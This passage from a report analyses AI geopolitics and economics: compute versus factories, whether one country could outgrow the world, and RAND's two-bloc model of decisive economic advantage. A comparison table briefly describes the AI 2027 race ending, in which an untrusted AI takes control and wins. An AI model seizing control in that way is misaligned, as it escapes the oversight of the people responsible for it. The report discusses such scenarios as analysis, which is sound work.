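People still lose their jobs despite the delay. According to Kokotajlo's interview, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. This happens about five years before superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligence comes before mass automation. In the group's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year, which is more than twice the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Ordinary people share in this growth through a payment called the Citizen's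 Dividend. Growth in the model would be even faster if the governments had not also agreed to limit robot production.

No country wins, and the plan is meant to prevent any country from winning. Critics doubt that governments would agree to it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The same reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably seize the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. Bayesian Investor's review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), describes the story as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty.

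Hidden chips are a more technical problem. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would reveal others. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's compute when Agent-4 designs its successor in about two months. A secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent would have 7.5 per cent as much compute as OpenBrain. If research slows in proportion, as *AI 2027* assumes for hidden data centres, the same work would take about 27 months, well within a ten-year delay.

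In some ways, this calculation makes Plan A look weaker than it is. The hidden chips would probably belong to many owners, and the secret project would first need an AI as good as Agent-4. But public research would give the project everyone else's algorithms. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion of the plan, one participant asks whether a secret project could also find a much more efficient, brain-like design. Another replies that breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. The plan's success therefore depends on AI research continuing to need many chips.

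### Chips or factories?

The table compares the scenarios, with the two endings of *AI 2027* in separate rows.

| Scenario | Trigger | Speed | Decisive resource | Winner | Role of full labour automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AI takes over AI research, around 2027 | A decade of progress in a year or less | Algorithms and chips, with energy to run them | The United States, if it protects its lead | Follows superintelligence and adds to the winner's power |
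| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state tries to monopolise superintelligence | Possibly a decade of progress in a year, unless rivals sabotage it | Chips, and the ability to disable a rival's | Nobody, while deterrence holds | Not needed |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain keeps using an AI that it cannot trust | Four months from superhuman researcher to superintelligence | Algorithms and chips, then robot factories | The AI systems | Comes after the AI has control and lets it survive without people |
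| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain replaces that AI and takes over its rivals' compute | Superintelligence by April 2028 | Chips | The United States, or the few people who control its AI | Comes after the bargain that decides the winner |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI arrives, perhaps by 2027 or 2028 | AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed | Chips | None named | Expected later, but not needed |
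| *AI 2040* | The United States and China make a deal in 2029 | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | Control over chips and robot production | No single country | Nearly complete before superintelligence |

Chips appear in every row because, in all of these scenarios, AI does the research that improves AI. Chinese researchers have sometimes made up for a shortage of compute with clever ideas, but once AI does the research on both sides, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers. If that research leads to superintelligence within months, and superintelligence quickly leads to victory, the United States' larger stock of chips gives it the advantage, regardless of the size of China's workforce and factories.

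The advantage shifts to China if the contest lasts long enough for robots to matter. China builds roughly three times as many motor vehicles as the United States, so if both countries converted the same share of their car factories, China would start with about three times the robot production. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States is three months ahead. If production doubles every year, a three-month head start makes American output only 19 per cent larger than it would otherwise be (2^(3/12) = 1.19). The United States would need a head start of about 19 months to match China's output.

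Slower construction makes existing factories matter even more. If production doubled only every four years, as electricity generation does in Binder's model, the head start would have to be more than six years. Sabotage or better American robot designs could reduce the lead needed. In the slowdown ending, hacking by American AI agents slows DeepCent's progress by 40 per cent. But these figures suggest that predictions of an American victory rely on AI winning through software, persuasion or new weapons before either country has time to out-build the other.

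This explains why writers can all expect full labour automation and still disagree about who will win. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expect the research to be so fast that it decides the winner. Hendrycks and colleagues are less sure that a brilliant design is enough, and note that Britain introduced the first tanks but Germany used them better in the next war. In *AI 2040*, where research is slow by agreement, governments have to limit robots as well as chips, because otherwise the country with the most factories could pull ahead without breaking any rule about AI.

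Most of the factories that make AI chips are in neither the United States nor China. *AI 2027* assumes that Taiwan still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips in 2027. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion of the island could turn the West's advantage in compute into a Chinese one, since China has been investing heavily in its own chip factories. After an invasion, an American lead in research would last only as long as the chips already in American data centres.

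## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The leading AI country might be able to dominate the world without attacking or sabotaging anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asks whether economic growth alone could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The leader would keep growing faster than everyone else until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Davidson calls his argument speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

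### Why a larger economy could pull away

Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output and pays for still more labour. Davidson expects this loop, together with the feedback loops that already drive growth, to make growth superexponential.

The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow at the same constant percentage rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Under superexponential growth, the larger economy also has the higher growth rate, so the gap widens. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

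Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
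|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a phase that ends before then. Most of the divergence also comes late, when growth is extremely fast. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and he thinks advanced technology might eventually allow output to double within weeks.

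If machines build more machines at a constant rate, two countries that reinvest the same share of their output keep the same relative size, so full automation alone does not let one country outgrow the rest. For the larger country to pull away, its growth rate must rise with its size, for instance because it can pay for more research and keep the discoveries to itself.

A country could also pull ahead by reinvesting more of its output. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that authoritarian countries may be able to sustain higher savings or ignore environmental rules, and that power could then shift away from democracies. In the machine economy described earlier, a country that reinvests 40 per cent of its output grows by 10 per cent a year, and one that reinvests 56 per cent grows by 18 per cent. If the two economies start at the same size and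 use identical AI, the second is about four times as large as the first after twenty years.

### Half of the world's output

The first objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade freely grow together, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world formed a bloc with the same technology, it would be about three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined.

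Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. If the American economy, with 25 per cent of world output, became eight times larger relative to the rest of the world, its share would reach 73 per cent (200 ÷ 275). The share itself cannot grow eightfold, because that would put it at 200 per cent.

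He also points out that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output between them. Whether they do depends on how economists compare prices across countries. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) puts the American share at only 16.4 per cent in 2017, probably because it adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By its figures, the United States, Europe without Russia, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong together had about 46 per cent. An alliance with a share so close to half of world output could not count on outgrowing the rest of the world.

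The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States cannot produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and to replace them it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, which he finds more plausible.

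The loss would matter less in a fast-growing economy. If output doubled every year, a country that lost two-thirds of it would recover in about 19 months. At the historical pace of one doubling every thirty years, recovery would take nearly half a century. But Davidson's example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the other countries lost only half of theirs because they could still trade with one another. That would erase the leader's advantage, leaving the two sides with equal output.

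Gradual withdrawal would avoid much of this cost but give rivals time to react. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and argues that the mere possibility of dominance could set off an arms race. A country on course to outgrow the world peacefully might therefore face conflict before it does so.

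### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to make each discovery from scratch, whereas a follower already knows that the technology works and may be able to buy an example and take it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods partly because they could adopt existing technologies.

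AI may be particularly easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to its AI, competitors can train their own models on the outputs. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts also expect spying to make any lead short-lived.

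To prevent copying, a government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales abroad. This would reduce the country's output, and Chinese AI companies might take the customers. Davidson also doubts that Americans would accept making themselves and other democracies poorer to gain dominance. He can imagine two situations in which a government would block these sales anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on chips to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

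Even if the United States led in AI, Davidson expects most of the resulting manufacturing to happen elsewhere. Just after AGI arrives, the United States would have plenty of AI to design products and direct work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be abroad. AI would be most valuable where it could use them. For example, an American system might direct workers in a German factory as they built the first advanced robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, so the location of today's factories would influence where industry grew later.

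American companies could still take much of the profit. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could charge the German manufacturer nearly everything it gained. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer would keep more. Davidson also wonders whether American companies could buy foreign factories over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy American technology.

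Copying might also be too slow. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader but otherwise identical. If output doubles every thirty years, the leader's economy is about 1 per cent larger than the follower's. If output doubles every year, it is 41 per cent larger, and if output doubles every month, it is 64 times larger. Followers with advanced AI could copy faster than people do today, which would shorten the delay. Whether the leader outgrows them therefore depends heavily on whether they can rent or build AI nearly as good as the leader's. When setting up its two-bloc model, RAND likewise describes the speed of diffusion as the main uncertainty for those who expect early leads to erode.

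The last objection is that a victorious bloc might split. If 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of the economy, can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk, use AI to make binding promises, or share an ideology that holds them together. He adds that a single country's government could prevent a split. He finds the points about ideology and government the most persuasive.

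Allies of the United States would still have reason to worry. If the alliance had 52 per cent of world output and the United States had 25 per cent, the United States would have almost half of the alliance's output. Once the alliance had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need to win over only one or two partners to outgrow the remaining allies.

A single company might guard its technology better than a country full of competing firms. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. In nine months, the company's capital would reach $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. He thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world this way, though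 he later added that physical capital might grow faster if AI went through an intelligence explosion first.

His conclusion about countries is also conditional. He thinks the leader in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it, and he does not know whether any country would make that effort.

### Resources in space

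Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues separately that a country with a temporary lead could use that lead to take control of the remaining energy and the solar system's materials. In the stronger of two versions of this argument, a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of these resources by being first. Davidson does not know whether space would work this way, since other countries would see the danger and try to claim a share.

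The weaker version assumes that each country gets resources in proportion to its output. A leader with 90 per cent of world output would normally lose that position once technology stopped improving and other countries caught up. But if it had by then taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, matching its technology would not be enough for them to match its output. *How to Make the Future Better* raises the same concern about a single company.

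A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, argues for the stronger version. It describes a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which powers machines that mine asteroids and build more collectors. It estimates that the collecting area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years of this feedback loop. If the first country had spent $500 million to start, a rival that began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors.

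These figures come from the writer's own modelling and depend on technology that does not exist. One commenter compared the gap between today's research and a self-building factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Davidson commented that growth on Earth might decide the contest before space mattered.

International law offers some protection. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or "by any other means". But American law allows companies to mine asteroids, so a country might gain control of most of the useful material without formally claiming any territory. A treaty would also be hard to enforce against a country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output.

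### A simulation with partial automation

In an earlier economic model, the United States gains a large advantage from AI, but for different reasons. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) divides the world into 17 regions that cover 99 per cent of its people and 98 per cent of its output. Simulated households work, save and retire. Each year, firms choose between their existing technology and a newer one that uses more capital and less labour.

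In the main scenario, automation shifts American income from workers to owners of capital ten times as fast as in the past. Capital's share rises from about 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060. Workers still receive 40 per cent, so this is far from full labour automation.

In one scenario, the United States adopts the new technology immediately, but China waits until 2046 because its labour is cheaper. American output in 2050 is more than 70 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, while world output hardly changes. An American firm that pays a warehouse packer $20 an hour will buy a machine that does the job for $5. Where wages are 8 per cent of the American level, as they are on average in sub-Saharan Africa, the packer would earn $1.60 an hour and the firm would not buy the machine.

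Much of the early American gain is investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Investors move their money to the automating countries to pay for machines, while households there save less because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates rise, and poorer countries find it harder to pay for factories and roads. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021), which describes the model behind the simulation, shows the effect even when automation continues at its past pace. By 2050, Mexico has 9.2 per cent less capital and 3.6 per cent less output than it would have without automation. The United States gains 5.1 per cent if every region can use the technology and 8.3 per cent if only Americans can, so it has some reason to prevent copying.

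Benzell and colleagues updated the simulation in August 2026 with newer population forecasts. The table compares their scenario of tenfold faster automation with one in which automation continues at its past pace.

| Share of world output | 2050, past pace | 2050, faster AI | 2100, past pace | 2100, faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.3% | 26.7% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| China | 19.2% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
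| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.1% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

With faster AI, the American share rises from about 16 per cent in 2017 to 26.7 per cent in 2050, then falls slightly without ever coming close to half. In Davidson's equation, a lead of that size would keep widening, but in the simulation it does not, because the researchers fixed the growth rates of underlying productivity in advance and AI does not speed up research. The simulation therefore cannot show whether Davidson is right about full automation, though it does show that a country can gain a great deal of economic power from automation without outgrowing the rest of the world.

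The simulation also shows how much population matters while workers are still necessary. Benzell and colleagues reran it with the United Nations' 2017 population forecasts, which gave China about 400 million more people in 2100 than the 2024 forecasts did. With the same advances in AI, China then ends the century with 29.5 per cent of world output and the United States with 20.3 per cent. If machines could do all the work, a change in expected Chinese births should have little effect on which country produces more.

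### Countries whose advantage is cheap labour

Cheap labour delays automation in these simulations, but it does not protect the countries that rely on it. In the faster-AI scenario, India and sub-Saharan Africa do not adopt the new technology before 2100. Because investment goes elsewhere, African output in 2100 is 23 per cent lower than if automation had continued at its past pace. African output per person falls from 4.6 to 1.6 per cent of the American level, partly because Americans become so much richer.

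Governments could force firms to automate, but this is not an easy remedy. In the 2021 model, a mandate raises output only in India, by at most 1.5 per cent, and it leaves all of India's low- and middle-skilled workers worse off.

Under full automation, machines would eventually cost less than even the lowest-paid workers. Companies would then choose factory sites based on energy, materials and political stability, but not wages, so poor countries could lose a familiar route out of poverty. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes how industrialisation and trade have allowed countries to grow quickly, and how some developing countries now move into services before building a solid industrial base. Countries usually expand into products that require similar know-how to those they already make. If machines make the clothes, a country that would have started with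 clothing may never acquire the skills to move on to electronics.

Countries also export labour through migration, and richer countries currently need those migrants. Benzell and colleagues estimate that if immigration to the United States had ended in 2025 and automation continued at its past pace, American output in 2100 would be 39 per cent lower. Full automation would remove most of this economic need, and so give rich countries one less reason to negotiate with migrants' home countries.

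In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that people in the Global South, their term for regions at a structural disadvantage in the world economy, could lose political power as well as income. Colonial economies exploited people but depended on their labour. In the worst of the paper's three futures, automated economies no longer need people in the Global South as workers or customers, and their "political leverage collapses". Rich countries still want their land and minerals, but need little local help to exploit them. In the best future, cheap expert AI makes a person's location irrelevant. Lechuga López and Lara consider a middle course most likely, in which existing inequality gradually deepens.

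They also think exclusion could begin long before machines can do all the work. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that relies on digital records to decide who gets a loan. It may refuse a market trader who deals in cash, even if her business is sound. Without a loan she does less business and builds up fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely. The paper offers this mechanism as a hypothesis and does not measure how often it happens.

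Technological diffusion is the main reason to expect a better outcome. Davidson's argument about German factories applies to poorer countries too, since they have many of the workers and raw materials that AI would need before robots became plentiful. Automation also shows some signs of spreading. ITIF's *Developing Countries Are Leading Global Growth in Robot Adoption* (2022) reports that robot adoption grew by about 70 per cent in North America and Europe between 2000 and 2016, and by more than 300 per cent in the rest of the world. But the rest of the world includes rich countries such as Japan and South Korea, and percentage growth can be high because few robots were in use at the start, so the figures are weak evidence about the poorest countries.

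Machines that can build more machines would make it easier for a poor country to start from almost nothing. If it had a hundredth as many machines as a rich country and its stock grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 48 years to reach the number the rich country has today. If the rich country's stock grew at the same rate, the poor country would still have only a hundredth as many. The poor country would need someone to sell it the first machines, but it would not need a large skilled workforce or decades of industrial experience.

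Demand for workers during the transition may not bring much bargaining power either. AI companies already depend on people in the Global South to prepare data, yet O'Neill and colleagues observe that the work is precarious and a few companies in richer countries capture the value. Workers who direct or supply the first robot factories could be in a similar position, especially if many countries compete for the same contracts.

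Diffusion could also enrich a country without giving most of its people any leverage. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites in the Global South, who have capital and international connections, to remain part of an AI-driven economy. A solar farm or copper mine run by imported machines would raise national output and perhaps government revenue, but a strike by local workers would not stop it.

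## When does an early lead in AI become permanent?

Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, as Tom Davidson of Forethought imagined, depends largely on how fast others can copy it. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026) puts copying into the same equations as the forces that could make a lead grow. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until nothing the follower could do would restore the balance in time to matter. The idea is modelled on Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but describes only a difference in resources, so a country could have one and never use it to dominate anyone.

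### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and treats AI agents as perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma follows four gaps between the blocs:

- Technology (x) is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or a machine does the work.
- Deployment (z) is how much labour a bloc has per person once its AI agents are included.
- Hardware (h) is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.
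- Capital (k) is the amount of other equipment per person, such as factories.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.61 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

where 0.3 is capital's share of income. If capital adjusts quickly, each bloc builds equipment in proportion to its productivity, and the income gap is simply x + z.

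In the example at the start of this report, the smaller bloc had 50 million workers and 400 million agents, with each agent doing the work of two people. That is 17 workers' worth of labour per person, compared with 1.4 in the larger bloc. With equal technology and fast capital, people in the smaller bloc would be twelve times as rich on average, but their bloc would produce only 21 per cent more in total because the larger bloc has ten times as many people. The gap in the model is in income per person, so even a very large gap can go with a modest lead in total output.

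Four equations describe how the gaps change, with a prime marking the change per year:

x′ = φ + λx·x + β·z

z′ = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ(z − h)

h′ = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

k′ = δ(y − k)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. They last between three months and two years, then fade.

How fast the technology gap changes also depends on its current size, through λx. If λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster, which is an intelligence explosion. The leader also learns from using AI widely, and β measures how much. If β is 0.3, a 10 per cent lead in deployment adds about 3 per cent to the technology lead each year.

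Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, which widens the deployment gap (ρ). The gap narrows as the follower imitates the leader and the leader runs out of new uses (λz). The term with τ applies only when the leader's lead in deployment would exceed its lead in hardware. The hardware shortage then slows deployment, and the hardware gap (h) replaces the deployment gap (z) in the technology and income equations, because nobody learns from AI that cannot run.

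A richer bloc can afford more chips and data centres (μ), while the follower catches up by building its own at the rate λh. The capital equation applies only when capital adjusts slowly, in which case the capital gap moves towards the income gap at δ, the rate at which equipment wears out.

### When do the gaps close?

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts quickly and the head start is over. Only technology and deployment then matter:

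x′ = λx·x + β·z

z′ = ρ·x + λz·z

To see whether the gaps close, suppose both change at the same percentage rate r, so that x′ = rx and z′ = rz. The equations become (r − λx)x = βz and (r − λz)z = ρx. Multiplying them together and cancelling xz gives

(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

which expands to

r² − (λx + λz)r + (λxλz − βρ) = 0

The two solutions for r add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. Both must be negative for the gaps to close, so their sum must be below zero and their product above it:

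λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

For an early lead to fade, the gaps in technology and deployment must tend to shrink on balance, and copying must be stronger than the loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment.

Suppose copying alone would shrink each gap by 20 per cent a year, and the leader starts 0.2 ahead in both technology and deployment. The table shows what happens with a weak loop and a stronger one.

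| | β and ρ both 0.1 | β and ρ both 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| λx + λz | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| λxλz | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Yearly change in each gap | −10% | +10% |
| Leader's income relative to the follower's at the start | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| After 10 years | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| After 20 years | 1.1 times | 19 times |

With the stronger loop, the leader is a hundred times as rich as its rival after about 24 years. The ratio rises faster and faster because the gap, which grows by 10 per cent a year, is the logarithm of that ratio.

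The size of the original lead does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. Even a huge lead would eventually disappear in the left-hand column, while even a tiny one would keep growing in the right-hand column. This follows from the assumption that copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. Sytsma notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit could settle at a large but finite size.

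In this case, the gaps always diverge when λx is positive. Because λz is negative throughout the model, a positive λx makes λxλz negative and therefore less than βρ, which is never negative.

When hardware is scarce but capital still adjusts quickly, the gap closes only if copying outweighs a loop in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, learns more from running AI on it and earns more again. The lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). In one of Sytsma's illustrations, called the stable gap, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow, since βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is only 0.0225. When hardware is scarce, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a follower. But if the leader reinvests enough of its income, the shortage hurts the follower, which cannot afford to build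 the hardware it lacks.

When hardware is plentiful, slow capital accumulation delays the growth in incomes but does not change the outcome. The leader takes longer to build the factories that its technology makes worthwhile, while the technology gap keeps widening.

### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn evenly and independently from wide ranges. The most important parameters are below.

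| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast past research loses its value, and estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research |
| λz, effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | How long it takes to build chip factories and data centres |
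| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending from about today's level to a wartime effort |
| β, deployment to technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, technology to deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

There were 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, whatever the combination. The head start mattered much more for how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years:

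| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start gives the leader a larger advantage to build on. With average values for φ and ξ, a two-year head start opens a gap of 1 in both technology and deployment before any copying or feedback. If capital adjusts quickly and hardware is not a constraint, that gap makes the leader about seven times as rich as the follower. With the highest values, the leader would be 55 times as rich.

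A hundredfold gap also requires very fast growth. If the blocs start level, the leader's income has to rise by 26 per cent a year relative to the follower's to open that gap in 20 years (100^(1/20) = 1.26). If the follower grew by 2 per cent a year, the leader would have to grow by 28 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. With equal populations, a leader that spent a tenth of its output on hardware after those 20 years would be spending ten times the follower's entire output every year.

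Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, included an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two relied solely on the loop between deployment and technology, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took as little as three years.

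These results show that a decisive economic advantage is possible without an intelligence explosion, which is one of the report's main claims, but that it is rare, at least at this scale. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a negative λx, and 82 of those, roughly 5 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

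The method cannot support reading the table of outcomes as giving an early leader about an even chance of becoming a hundred times as rich as its rival. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes models that predict how a system will behave from computational experiments that help people reason about a system they do not understand well. RAND lists Sytsma's report under exploratory modelling. The ranges are wide because the uncertainty is deep. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* counts uncertainty as deep when experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities. Drawing values evenly from a range is a way to cover it and does not require assuming that every value is equally likely.

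The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of draws are positive (0.50 ÷ 0.80). A positive value guarantees divergence in the simplest case, and also when hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly. The finding that about four-fifths of runs diverge therefore depends heavily on where the range ends. If the range had stopped at its midpoint of 0.10, the value Sytsma uses elsewhere to illustrate an intelligence explosion, only a quarter of draws would have been positive.

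Readers can substitute their own estimate of how likely a self-reinforcing technology gap is. The next table combines the 78 per cent and 5 per cent above in different proportions to reflect different estimates, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the technology gap reinforces itself | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
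| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

Even these figures depend on the other ranges, which also make divergence more likely. When β and ρ are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25. If λx is negative, λxλz cannot exceed 0.108 (0.30 × 0.36). In the simplest case, the loop between deployment and technology would therefore outweigh copying in about 86 per cent of the draws without an intelligence explosion. Many of the runs that converge seem to do so because hardware is scarce.

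The simulations also simplify by drawing λx and λz independently. If AI is easy to copy, followers will probably catch up quickly in both technology and deployment, so the two values should tend to be strongly negative together. The simulations often combine fast catch-up in one with slow catch-up in the other.

Sytsma tested several other choices. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the share of runs with a decisive economic advantage by less than one percentage point, and widening the range for wear on equipment made no material difference. A fiftyfold threshold gave almost the same results as a hundredfold one. None of these tests changed the range for λx, the assumption that matters most, so they offer little reassurance about it.

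Divergence can also produce only a modest gap over 20 years. About 28 per cent of runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and Sytsma gives their average income ratio after 20 years as 1.3. The figure is probably an average of logarithms, since about 1 per cent of all runs ended with gaps between fiftyfold and a hundredfold, which would make an ordinary average higher. Either way, a typical leader in this group was about 30 per cent richer, which takes only 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. These runs count as a decisive economic advantage because the lead would keep growing in the model. A government might reasonably not consider a 30 per cent gap decisive, since it would have twenty years to respond.

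### Does a lead in AI research reinforce itself?

Sytsma bases the upper end of the range for λx on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, or grows by 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes its software improve four times as fast, that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting lead survives copying. The technology gap then grows by about 0.53 a year (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4), which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

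The half and the quarter are simplifying assumptions, though some earlier research supports the half. The six months is also uncertain. Forethought chose it as a compromise between an estimate of eight months for the efficiency of training AI, which could be anywhere from five to fourteen, and an estimate of four months for the cost of running it. At fourteen months, the same calculation would give 0.22.

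A more basic problem is that the calculation treats λx as the amount by which the gap grows each year, whatever its size, whereas the model multiplies λx by the current gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model, the gap grows more slowly than the calculation implies when the lead is smaller than this, and much faster when it is larger. The upper bound is better treated as a guess than as an estimate.

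In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review estimates of the returns to research effort to assess whether AI research could accelerate itself. If these returns are above 1, automated researchers improve AI fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

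But other bottlenecks are likely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI laboratories to test whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their model suggests they can, but the version that accounts for how large the most advanced AI models have become suggests they can't. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of AI's gains in efficiency and its progress in taking over the research tasks that still need people. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but they say the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one.

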